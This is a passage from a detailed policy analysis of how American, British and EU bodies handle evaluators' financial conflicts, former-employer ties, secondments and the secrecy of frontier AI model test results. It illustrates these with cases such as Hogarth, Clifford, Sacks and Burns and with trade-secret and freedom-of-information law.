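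Hogarth had investments in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He agreed with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, that he would not hold investments directly related to the work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his investment in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it outside the taskforce's scope.

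Unusually, Hogarth received what the shares were worth on the date he became chair in June 2023, whatever their value when he sold them. If a holding rose from £100,000 on that date to £300,000 at the sale, he would have received £100,000.

The fixed price removed his financial interest in those companies' success from his first day, even though the sales took longer. Under section 208, an American official would keep any gain before the sale but could not work on the company until then. The British approach seems better for someone in charge of a whole office, who can hardly stay out of every discussion about Anthropic.

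Selling shares can also be very expensive. Anthropic was worth a few billion dollars in mid-2023, a tiny fraction of its value when it listed. The department does not say when Hogarth sold, who bought the shares or how much he gave up.

Selling at a fixed price also requires a buyer, and nobody will pay an old price for shares that have since fallen. Hogarth did not sell his stake in Stability AI. The department says he has made arrangements to receive no personal financial gain from it, but does not explain how they work or why he kept the shares.

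He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he held an interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed not to take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He could not have a direct economic interest in those companies, except for passive minority stakes held through a collective fund, so he might still have gained a little if one of those funds did well.

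The department decided that several of his other holdings were unrelated to the institute's work, but it does not list them all, so the public has to trust its judgement about which ones are related. That judgement can also go out of date, because a company with no connection to frontier AI may be building it a year later.

### Share bans for drug reviewers and bank supervisors

Drug and bank regulators often ban certain shares outright instead of deciding case by case. At the Food and Drug Administration, employees who must file financial disclosure reports, along with their spouses and minor children, cannot own shares in "significantly regulated" companies. The term broadly covers companies that get at least 10% of their sales from products the agency regulates. A company with no sales counts if it works mainly in a regulated field, so the ban covers young biotechnology firms with no approved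 drug. Employees who do not have to file reports can keep small holdings.

Such a ban applies whatever the employee is working on. A reviewer who handles only heart drugs cannot own shares in a company that makes only cancer drugs. The ban is stricter than section 208 but easier to follow, and it lets managers move reviewers between projects without checking their investments each time.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, similarly prohibits certain staff from owning shares in commercial banks. The general $15,000 exemption does not override this ban. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who breaks the ban by buying $2,000 of a bank's shares cannot rely on the exemption to work on matters involving that bank.

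Loans can also create a conflict of interest, because a bank could reward a lenient examiner with cheap credit. Federal criminal law bars examiners from accepting loans from banks they examine and bars those banks from offering such loans. Congress relaxed the rule in 2003 to allow credit cards and home mortgages on ordinary terms, because examiners need access to credit.

Some agencies also restrict which investment funds their staff can own. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, banned its staff from owning funds that focus on the businesses it directly regulates, according to the Office of Government Ethics. A testing office could likewise ban its staff from owning funds that focus on AI.

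### The Federal Reserve trading affair

The Federal Reserve already had rules on bank shares when its leaders' other investments caused a scandal. In September 2021, financial disclosures showed that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made several stock trades of more than $1 million each in 2020. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in real estate investment trusts while the Fed was supporting the mortgage market. Both left within weeks, and Rosengren cited his health.

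The vice chair, Richard Clarida, then came under scrutiny for buying between $1 million and $5 million of a stock fund in February 2020, a day before the Fed's chair signalled that the Fed might act to support the economy. Clarida later corrected his disclosures to show that he had sold the same fund three days before buying it back. He resigned in January 2022, shortly before his term ended. The Fed's inspector general did not find that any of the three had broken trading laws, but concluded that Kaplan's and Rosengren's trades created the appearance of a conflict.

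The Fed adopted stricter rules for senior officials in February 2022. They can no longer buy individual company shares or funds that focus on one industry. For most other trades, they need approval and must give 45 days' notice, which they cannot withdraw. They must keep investments for at least a year and cannot trade during periods of severe market stress.

The 45-day notice period would work well for AI evaluators. Pre-deployment tests usually last weeks, so if an evaluator learned something valuable and filed a request to trade, the model would often be public before the notice period ended.

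### No known equivalent at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department does not appear to ban CAISI's staff from holding AI shares. Other agencies have banned shareholdings through supplementary ethics regulations, which need the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics. Commerce has no such regulation for AI, so it relies on section 208, financial disclosure and case-by-case decisions. Collin Burns, for example, gave up shares in Anthropic to become CAISI's director.

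The Commerce Department already has a precedent for restricting what its staff can acquire. Federal law bars employees of its Patent and Trademark Office, which decides who gets a patent, from acquiring an interest in one except through inheritance. The ban continues for a year after they leave.

A ban on holding shares or options in AI companies would be hard to write. Most large technology companies now develop or invest in AI, so a broad ban could cover much of the stock market. A ban limited to developers with access agreements would be simpler, and managers could add a company to the list when it signed an agreement.

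### A researcher with $2 million of shares

Suppose a researcher leaves an unlisted company with $2 million of vested shares and some unvested options. The company is OpenAI if they are joining an AI testing office, or a drug company or bank if they are joining one of the other regulators.

Employees usually forfeit unvested options when they leave a company, so these options raise a conflict-of-interest concern only if the company agrees to let the researcher keep them.

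| New employer | The $2 million of shares | Options the researcher keeps |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No OpenAI tests until the researcher sells or gets a waiver; possibly no tests of close rivals | The same, even if the options are worth very little |
| UK AISI | The researcher declares them and the department decides what to do | The researcher declares them and the department decides |
| Food and Drug Administration, as a drug reviewer | The researcher must sell if the company is significantly regulated | The researcher must normally give them up |
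| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, as a bank examiner | The researcher must sell if the ban covers the post | The researcher must normally give them up |

At CAISI, the researcher would probably want to sell their $2 million of OpenAI shares, since they would be much less useful if they couldn't test OpenAI's models. If the shares cost them almost nothing, the federal tax could be about $476,000, at the top combined rate of 23.8%. A certificate of divestiture would let them reinvest the full $2 million and pay the tax later. But they would still need OpenAI's permission to sell, and if that took a year, they might spend the year testing other companies' models or none at all.

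At UK AISI, the department could ask the researcher to accept the same terms as Hogarth. If the shares doubled in value before the researcher found a buyer, the researcher would give up $2 million of profit, while a colleague who made the same move to CAISI would keep it. A wealthy investor might accept that for a prominent public role, but asking the same of an evaluator on a civil service salary would make it much harder to recruit from AI companies.

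## Managing ties to former employers and outside roles

An evaluator who has sold all their shares in a developer may still be owed a bonus or have been promised their old job back. Some evaluators may have invented the safety methods they now test, so a bad result would damage their reputation. In the United States, section 208 covers the promised job, and it covers the unpaid bonus if the amount or payment depends on the company's performance. A separate ethics regulation covers some of the other ties.

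### The American one-year rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), federal employees have a "covered relationship" with anyone they worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. They also have one with household members, close relatives, and any company that employs their spouse, parent or child.

When a former employer is a party to a particular matter, such as a test of its model, the process has three steps:

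1. The evaluator considers whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. An ethics official can help, or can decide the question independently.
2. If the answer is yes, the evaluator stays out of the test.
3. A designated official can still authorise them to take part, if the government's need for them outweighs the doubt about the agency's integrity.

The official can consider how sensitive the work is, how much discretion the evaluator would have, and how hard it would be to find someone else. Changing the evaluator's duties may also help, for example by having them run tests that a colleague designed and will interpret. The evaluator's reputation for honesty does not count, so officials cannot exempt people simply because they trust them.

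An official has to record an authorisation in writing only if the employee asks. A developer might therefore find no record of why an official let a rival's former researcher test that rival's model.

One of the regulation's examples involves a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission who recently worked for a brokerage. The agency would probably keep them off an insider-trading investigation of that firm, but might let them review one of its routine filings. By the same logic, CAISI might let a former OpenAI researcher rerun a standard benchmark on a model that is already on sale, but not let them judge how dangerous OpenAI's next model is.

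Friendship alone does not create a covered relationship, but it can still be a reason to step aside. In another of the regulation's examples, a Defense Department official is testing a new jet engine, and their lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. There, the official could reasonably decide to withdraw. But the regulation leaves that decision largely to the official, and few people are good judges of how a friendship affects them.

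The rule has three gaps that matter for AI testing. It applies only to matters involving specific parties, so a researcher who left Google DeepMind last week could help write a testing standard for all frontier developers. It does not automatically stop a former OpenAI employee from testing Anthropic's models, although Anthropic might object to this more strongly than OpenAI would object to its former staff testing its own models. And it lasts only a year after resignation, so someone who designed a company's safeguards could be testing them 13 months after leaving.

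### Unpaid bonuses, severance and a right to return

The one-year limit does not apply while the former employer still owes the evaluator money. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), an unpaid bonus or severance payment keeps the covered relationship going until the company pays it. If the amount depends on the company's profits, section 208 also applies, and the evaluator needs a waiver to work on anything that would affect those profits. A fixed amount is usually less of a problem, unless the test could affect the company's ability or willingness to pay.

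A right to return to the former employer is more serious. Section 208 covers an agreed future job as well as one under negotiation, so a researcher on two years' leave from Anthropic, with a guaranteed job afterward, would be in much the same legal position as a current employee. Giving up the guarantee would solve the legal problem, though both sides might still expect the researcher to come back.

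The two-year ban that can follow early vesting also applies to other special leaving payments. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines these "covered payments" as anything worth more than $10,000 that a company decides to give someone after learning that they may join the government, outside its normal pay and benefits programmes.

Suppose a developer pays a departing researcher $80,000 under its standard severance plan and adds $50,000 because they are joining CAISI. Only the $50,000 triggers the two-year ban. The two years start when the researcher receives the money, so if the company pays it three months after they join CAISI, the ban covers their first 27 months there.

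The agency's head can waive the two-year ban only after finding that the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the employee's impartiality. The office's need for the employee can justify an authorisation under the one-year rule, but not a waiver of the two-year ban. Because the two-year ban is harder to lift, a researcher has good reason to refuse a generous parting gift from an employer.

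President Biden also issued an executive order requiring political appointees to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, even if they had received no special payment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The British equivalent

Britain has no fixed recusal period for civil servants who used to work for a company they now deal with. As with shares, their department decides how to manage a conflict. The Civil Service Code requires civil servants to act objectively and impartially. A manager at UK AISI could keep a former Google DeepMind researcher away from that company's models for three months or three years, or could decide that the researcher's old job was unrelated to the test.

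This flexibility lets the institute treat a former safety lead differently from someone who worked in payroll. But developers cannot know in advance how the institute will treat their rivals' former staff, and it publishes no policy on the subject.

English courts test for apparent bias by asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased. The House of Lords settled this test in *Porter v Magill* in 2001. Its wording is close to the American regulation's, but a developer would struggle to use it against UK AISI, because courts review official decisions and a test report from an institute that cannot block a release may not count as one.

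### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, and reportedly gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. Duncan reported in The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, that the White House pushed Burns out after four days.

The Commerce Department described the episode differently. Its officials told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. They said the department had decided to go in a different direction and cited no ethics rule.

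SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Ethics law did not require Burns to leave. If he had sold his Anthropic shares and the company owed him nothing, section 208 would not have kept him away from its models. The one-year rule would have kept him away until about April 2027, unless an official authorised him to take part. His earlier job at OpenAI would have mattered only if he had left it within the previous year. The regulation also states that employees do not have to step aside because of their political or moral views.

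One practical argument against the appointment remained. In April 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had access agreements with CAISI, so a director recused from Anthropic could not have taken part in half of the centre's relationships with developers. A deputy could have handled Anthropic, but that deputy would have reported to Burns on everything else. A government might reasonably decide that the head of such a small office should not need a long recusal. That would be a good reason to choose someone else in the first place, but the administration knew where Burns had worked when it picked him.

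The reported reason for his removal is more troubling than the recusal problem. If the White House will remove an official because it is angry with their former employer, researchers may conclude that following the ethics rules will not protect their jobs. Some will not apply, especially if they have to sell valuable shares first. Those who do join may develop another bias, learning to avoid findings that seem to favour an unpopular company.

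Fall had no such tie to a developer, but he resigned after three months. The administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In November the head of NIST was still the centre's acting director, ABC News reported.

### Special government employees

Special government employees, the outside experts who serve for up to 130 days a year, can keep their other jobs. Unlike regular employees, they can accept pay from a private employer for the time they spend on government work. This arrangement could suit a university biologist whom CAISI needs for a few weeks a year.

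It would suit a developer's employee much less well. Section 208 still applies, so someone who kept a job at OpenAI would need a waiver to work on a test that affected OpenAI's finances. Members of formal advisory committees can get waivers more easily, because the appointing official can decide that the need for their services outweighs the conflict, even if the financial interest is large.

The best-known special government employee in AI policy was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. His case shows how much a waiver can permit, although he made policy rather than testing models.

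The White House gave Trump's AI and crypto czar two ethics waivers in March 2025. The first covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That wording covers industry-wide policy but would not extend to a case about one company. The second covered his AI investments. In both, the White House found that his remaining holdings were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

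The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that Sacks kept at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI, directly or through Craft, though he had sold or was selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, among others. The AI waiver classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the rest as software or hardware, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House argued that many of the software companies did not yet materially use AI in their main business, but admitted that they probably would.

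Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars at great personal cost and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver.

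The number of investments does not settle the argument, because 449 tiny stakes could matter less than one large one. But the public filings do not give the value of the stakes Sacks kept or the dates he sold the others. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether his holdings were "not so substantial", the central finding in both waivers.

The 130-day limit is also hard to check. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which eight Democratic and independent lawmakers calculated that Sacks would have reached it on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House counted only the days he did government work. Reuters reported that Sacks stepped down in March 2026, saying his time as a special employee was over, and became co-chair of the president's council of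 science and technology advisers. Trump has since asked that council for a report on the risks of AI.

A testing office could avoid most of these disputes by publishing a part-time adviser's days of service, the approximate size of any holdings they keep, and the tests they may not join.

### Matt Clifford's conditions

Britain handled a similar case with a detailed contract. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, joined UK AISI's advisory board in November 2023 and became its vice-chair. In January 2025 he also became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, while remaining chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), published by the institute's parent department, DSIT, lists about 40 direct investments and the conditions he accepted for the adviser's job.

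The conditions covered any company with a significant part of its business in AI, computing infrastructure or digital skills. During the appointment, Clifford could not make new investments in such companies, or change the size of his existing ones without written permission. He had to stay out of investment decisions and public procurement, and leave any discussion in which he had a financial interest or another interest that might suggest "a danger of bias".

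Clifford agreed, on terms similar to Hogarth's, to sell his stake in Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed. He had sold the whole stake by February 2025.

Some conditions continued for ten weeks after the appointment ended. During that time, Clifford could not take part in investment decisions or give investment advice to Entrepreneur First, and could not advise the AI companies in its portfolio. The department's top civil servant could release him early by confirming that he had no confidential information of commercial value. A single model's test results would probably no longer be secret after ten weeks, but a developer's plans for the next year would still be valuable.

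Freezing an investment stops an adviser from trading on what they learn, but they still gain if government policy makes AI companies more valuable. Clifford kept stakes in several AI companies, and an adviser on AI opportunities could hardly avoid every discussion that might affect those companies. The register omits the size of his holdings, but it lists each company and sets out exactly what he could not do, so the public can judge his case more easily than Sacks's.

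The department told Clifford it did not expect his role at UK AISI to conflict with the adviser's job. That was probably reasonable if the board only advised on strategy, but less so if its members saw results from unreleased models, because several of his companies could compete with the developers or buy from them.

Clifford's case also followed a scandal over another official's outside job. In 2015 Bill Crothers began advising the finance company Greensill Capital while he was still the government's chief commercial officer, with the Cabinet Office's approval. The government tightened its checks on outside jobs after the arrangement became public in 2021.

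### Secondees

A secondee's original employer may keep paying their salary while they work for the government. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profit organisations and state governments lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years. Companies cannot lend staff under this law. British departments can take secondees from companies, and a researcher on loan from a developer would have the same conflicts as a current employee.

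Commercial ties can remain even when companies are excluded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Both Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

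The report does not show that anyone broke the rules, and people can support a company's preferred policy because they agree with it. But American law would usually not cover this kind of tie. A secondee has a covered relationship with the non-profit that employs them, and section 208 treats its financial interests as their own. Neither rule automatically extends to the investments of the non-profit's donors. An evaluator from a university laboratory that relies on a developer's grants or free computing time comes closer to being covered, because the university itself could lose that support.

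In a simpler case, Clifford declared in his register that a family member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, had been on secondment to the department. The declaration let officials decide whether the tie mattered.

### The EU's scientific panel and the European Medicines Agency

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Act requires all panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, to publish a declaration of interests, and to take instructions from no one.

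A current OpenAI employee clearly fails that test. The Act does not specify how long a former employee must wait, or whether a professor with a research grant from Google is independent. The Commission has to decide such cases when it selects experts and assigns their work.

The European Medicines Agency has more detailed rules, because it relies on thousands of outside experts and many of the best ones have worked with drug companies. It sorts them into three levels:

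- Level 1 experts have declared no relevant interests.
- Level 2 experts have indirect interests, such as running a company's clinical trial or working for an institution that receives its grants.
- Level 3 experts have direct interests, such as shares, consultancy work or a job at a company.

Besides the level, the agency considers how recent the interest is and what the expert would be doing. It applies stricter limits to committee chairs and a medicine's lead assessors than to ordinary committee members, and the loosest limits to people who only give advice. Current employees of drug companies cannot take part in assessments. Restrictions for most past interests ease over three years, though shares stop counting as soon as the expert sells them. An expert who led a medicine's development must stay away from that medicine for their whole term.

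If a specialist has a conflict of interest, the agency can in some cases still hear them as an "expert witness", who answers the committee's questions but takes no part in its conclusions.

The table compares how each body treats people from the companies it assesses.

| Body | Current employee | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Needs a waiver for any test affecting the employer | Stays out of the company's tests for a year, unless an official authorises them |
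| UK AISI | The department decides | The department decides |
| EU scientific panel | Cannot serve | The Act sets no fixed period |
| European Medicines Agency | Cannot take part in assessments | Usually restricted for three years, and for longer on medicines they helped lead |

### Strict exclusion or limited roles

A three-year ban would deprive AI testing of useful expertise. Drug development takes many years, so an expert's knowledge stays relevant after a long wait, but a researcher who left a frontier developer three years ago may never have worked with the training methods behind its current models. Someone's ties to a former employer are strongest in the year after they leave, but that is also when they know most about how to bring out a model's full abilities.

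How many evaluators the ban excludes depends mainly on which tests it covers. Suppose a testing office has ten evaluators, two from each of five developers. If they avoid only their former employers' models, eight people can test any given model. If they must also avoid models from their former employers' rivals, nobody can test any of the five developers' models. Even the narrower ban can leave small specialist teams short of staff. If two of an office's three biologists came from Anthropic, only the third could test Anthropic's models.

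A permanent ban on hiring people who used to work for AI developers would have kept out UK AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist. Both have now worked at the institute long enough that a time-limited recusal like those used in the US would have expired.

The European Medicines Agency's approach could work well for testing offices if they shortened its restriction periods. A researcher who had just left OpenAI could explain how its models respond to different prompts and check that a test was not underestimating them. Colleagues without that tie would choose the tests, interpret the results and write the report. After a year, the researcher could participate fully, except in judging safeguards they had designed.

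This would not remove all influence. A former insider who says that a worrying result comes from a badly designed test may persuade the whole team, especially if nobody else knows the model as well. The office could record that advice and ask a second specialist, perhaps from a rival developer, to check it. The check would need the first developer's consent if its access agreement limits who may see the results.

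## Agreeing what must be kept secret, and under which law

An access agreement can specify whether a former OpenAI researcher may see how Anthropic's next model performed in a test. It can also limit what evaluators do with the model, how long they keep the results and what they publish. But it cannot make leaking a crime, and neither the American nor the British government can sign away the public's right to request official documents. Developers depend on general secrecy law, most of which is much older than frontier AI, for criminal penalties and for grounds on which governments can refuse those requests.

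### What an access agreement has to settle

Confidential information is hard to define in a model test. Material from the developer is the easier part, because the developer can mark it as confidential before sending it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work when they worked with the two testing offices on those safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. But evaluators produce the test results themselves, so an agreement that covers only marked documents would leave out the model's score on a hacking test, which rivals and investors would want to know.

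The agreement also has to limit how the government uses a developer's secrets, because officials can misuse a secret without revealing it. A developer might welcome a safety test but object if officials used the results to choose a supplier or, at the NSA, to plan a spying operation.

Developers will also want to know whether contractors, other agencies and foreign governments can see their material. Listing by name the people who can see it offers the most protection and would let a developer spot a rival's former employee, but it would also give the developer some influence over who judges its product. Listing roles instead, and letting the testing office choose the people, seems safer.

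How long secrecy should last depends on the information. A launch date is worthless to competitors after the launch, but a training method could stay valuable for years. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw. A single time limit would be too short for some information and unnecessarily long for the rest.

Deletion is complicated because public bodies must keep records of their work. American agencies can destroy federal records only under approved schedules, and British departments have similar duties. An agreement can more easily require evaluators to delete their copy of the model than to delete their own notes and results. Deleting everything would also be unwise, because nobody could then check a disputed finding.

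Most developers will ask to read a report before the office publishes it. This is reasonable, because evaluators may not recognise a trade secret. But the agreement should set a deadline for the review and let the developer object only to confidential material. Otherwise, the developer could use the review to delay an embarrassing result.

The agreement should also cover what happens after a leak. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the British government's AI regulation team provides that the arrangement ends or pauses immediately, without notice, if either side commits a significant security breach. That memorandum covered cooperation with a research organisation, not model testing, but a developer would probably want the same right to cut off access.

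### Which terms are public

The British government has published three memoranda that its technology department, DSIT, signed with developers. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues Anthropic's research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) suggests a new programme for sharing technical information. *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes furthest, promising UK AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models.

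None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and none explains how evaluators must protect an unreleased model. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March that the full details of the agreements were on the government's website (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The memoranda are published there in full, but each allows for separate binding agreements. If the institute has contracts on secrecy, they are probably among those separate agreements.

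The American agreements are harder to examine because NIST announces them without publishing their texts. The table lists what the two governments have disclosed about each term.

| Term | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as confidential | No public definition | No public definition |
| Permitted uses | Joint research on safety, security and resilience, in the Google DeepMind memorandum | Evaluations, research, information-sharing and voluntary product improvements |
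| Who may see the material | Not public | Evaluators from across government may take part |
| How long secrecy lasts | Not public, though the Google DeepMind memorandum itself runs for 36 months | Not public |
| Return or deletion | Not public | Not public |
| Developer's review before publication | Not public | Not public |

Testing offices also have secrets to protect. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. An access agreement therefore has to bind the developer as well, especially if the developer's staff help set up a test or receive detailed results.

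Publishing the standard terms would not expose any of this. A competitor would gain nothing useful from knowing that evaluators must delete a model after 60 days, but other developers and the public could judge whether the protection is adequate.

### The secrecy wording in Executive Order 14409

The White House order that created the NSA's testing channel requires that, when a developer hands over a covered model, the government's access meet "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

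The order defines none of these terms. It also says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue for a breach of the order and would need to rely on a binding agreement or a statute.

The law firm Latham & Watkins told clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that limits on the government's access to weights would matter to many developers when deciding whether to take part. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, advised developers to examine the terms closely before opting in. It added that foreign developers might face security objections at home if they gave a model to an American intelligence agency.

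The White House framework, reported as finished in August, was supposed to supply the missing terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified. A day later, companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called the current draft, so the framework may still have been unfinished. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and no outlet appears to have reported its release since.

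Conner asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, whatever the terms of its own agreements.

### The Trade Secrets Act

Federal employees have a duty of secrecy even without an access agreement. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for them to disclose business secrets they learn through their jobs, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It covers a company's processes and operations as well as its trade secrets. An evaluator who told a friend how OpenAI filters dangerous requests would probably be breaking it. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and a convicted employee must also lose their job.

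In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully. The Act mainly covers federal officers and employees, so an agency usually needs a contract or nondisclosure agreement to bind outside contractors.

The government may owe a company money if it discloses data it promised to keep secret. Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides while federal law guaranteed confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing those data could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would owe compensation. The guarantee was in a statute, so a developer with only a non-binding memorandum would have a weaker claim.

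### American freedom of information requests

Anyone, including a rival developer, can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must normally release the rest.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamps. Courts had often required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and has done so, and the government has promised to do the same.

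This makes the access agreement useful in a dispute over a records request, because it can serve as the government's promise of secrecy. The court left open whether a promise is always necessary, but a developer would be unwise to go without one. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must also foresee some harm from releasing information before it can withhold it, unless another law forbids the release. Courts have disagreed about what that means for exemption 4.

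The words "obtained from a person" in exemption 4 make test results harder to withhold. A document in which a developer describes its training data clearly meets that requirement, but a CAISI evaluator's conclusion that the model's safeguards are weak is the government's own. CAISI could withhold that conclusion under exemption 4 only to the extent that it would reveal what the developer supplied.

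The developer could argue that everything the model produces in a test comes from the company because the company supplied the model, but no court appears to have decided this. So an evaluator could commit a crime by leaking a finding that CAISI would have to release to anyone who asked.

### Joint research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, could solve this problem. Under section 3710a of Title 15, a federal laboratory such as NIST can use one to do research with a company. The law forbids disclosure of confidential information the company supplies. It also lets the laboratory protect information produced by the joint research for up to five years, if that information would have been confidential had the company supplied it.

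A score from a hacking test could fit that description. Five years is far longer than most models stay commercially important, but a technique for making a biological weapon would still be dangerous when the protection expired.

CAISI uses this type of agreement. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced one with a non-profit that develops software for secure computing. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers take the same form. Axios described the updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, but an agreement's title does not necessarily settle its legal status. NIST could easily clarify this, and developers would then know whether the results can be protected for five years.

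### Dangerous findings and the NSA

American freedom-of-information law has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release maps showing how far an explosion at one of its weapons depots might reach. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy had used covered only personnel matters, and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider another exemption.

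A testing office could face a similar problem with a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack. If the prompt concerns national security, the government could classify it and rely on exemption 1. Other exemptions protect some law-enforcement records and information that specific statutes keep secret. Evaluators should get advice on this before a test starts, because they may produce dangerous information on an ordinary office computer.

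A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities. A developer worried about public records requests is therefore much better protected with the NSA than with CAISI, though the public would learn less.

Reports of software flaws may also pass through a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that Executive Order 14409 creates to coordinate how companies and agencies find and fix flaws. Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order does not say whether the Freedom of Information Act covers what companies submit, or whether the government could later use it against the companies. Ropes & Gray warned that people suing a company might also obtain the information by subpoena.

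Someone could request the unpublished framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 would let the government withhold any classified passages, but not the rest. An agency would have difficulty claiming that the framework was part of its internal deliberations, because it is a finished policy that officials had shown to companies.

### British secrecy law

Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. A developer's main protection is the duty of confidence, which comes from case law. In *Coco v Clark* (1969), the High Court set three conditions for a breach. The information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply it should be kept secret, and they must use it without permission, usually to the owner's detriment.

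An unreleased model would easily meet the first two conditions, even without a written agreement. The developer could ask a court for an injunction to stop a leak, or for damages afterwards. A court can allow a disclosure if the public interest in it is strong enough, so an evaluator who revealed a serious danger might have a defence.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 carries criminal penalties, but it protects the state and the public more than companies, and would not cover the launch date of a chatbot, for example. It applies to damaging disclosures by civil servants and government contractors about defence and international relations, with similar rules for security and intelligence.

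The Act also covers information whose disclosure leads to a crime or would be likely to, which could include a method for getting a model to help with hacking. It applies to evaluators whether or not they have signed anything, and the maximum sentence is two years. The National Security Act 2023 separately makes it a crime to give trade secrets to a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

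Criminal law is weaker in Britain than in the United States for ordinary commercial leaks. An American evaluator who told a competitor about a developer's training methods could go to prison, while a British evaluator would more likely lose their job and face a civil claim, unless another offence, such as bribery, applied.

### British freedom of information requests

The UK's AI Security Institute has to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office rather than the technology department that founded it, so the Cabinet Office should normally handle these requests. The technology department probably still holds some relevant papers, including those about the memoranda.

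Several exemptions could apply to a test report:

- Section 41 covers information that someone gave the government in confidence, if they could successfully sue over its release.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests.
- Section 23 covers information supplied by, or relating to, security bodies such as GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.
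- Sections 24 and 38 cover risks to national security and to people's health or safety.

Sections 23 and 41 are absolute exemptions, so officials do not have to apply the Act's separate public-interest test, although the public interest can still affect whether a claim for breach of confidence would succeed. For the others, officials must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

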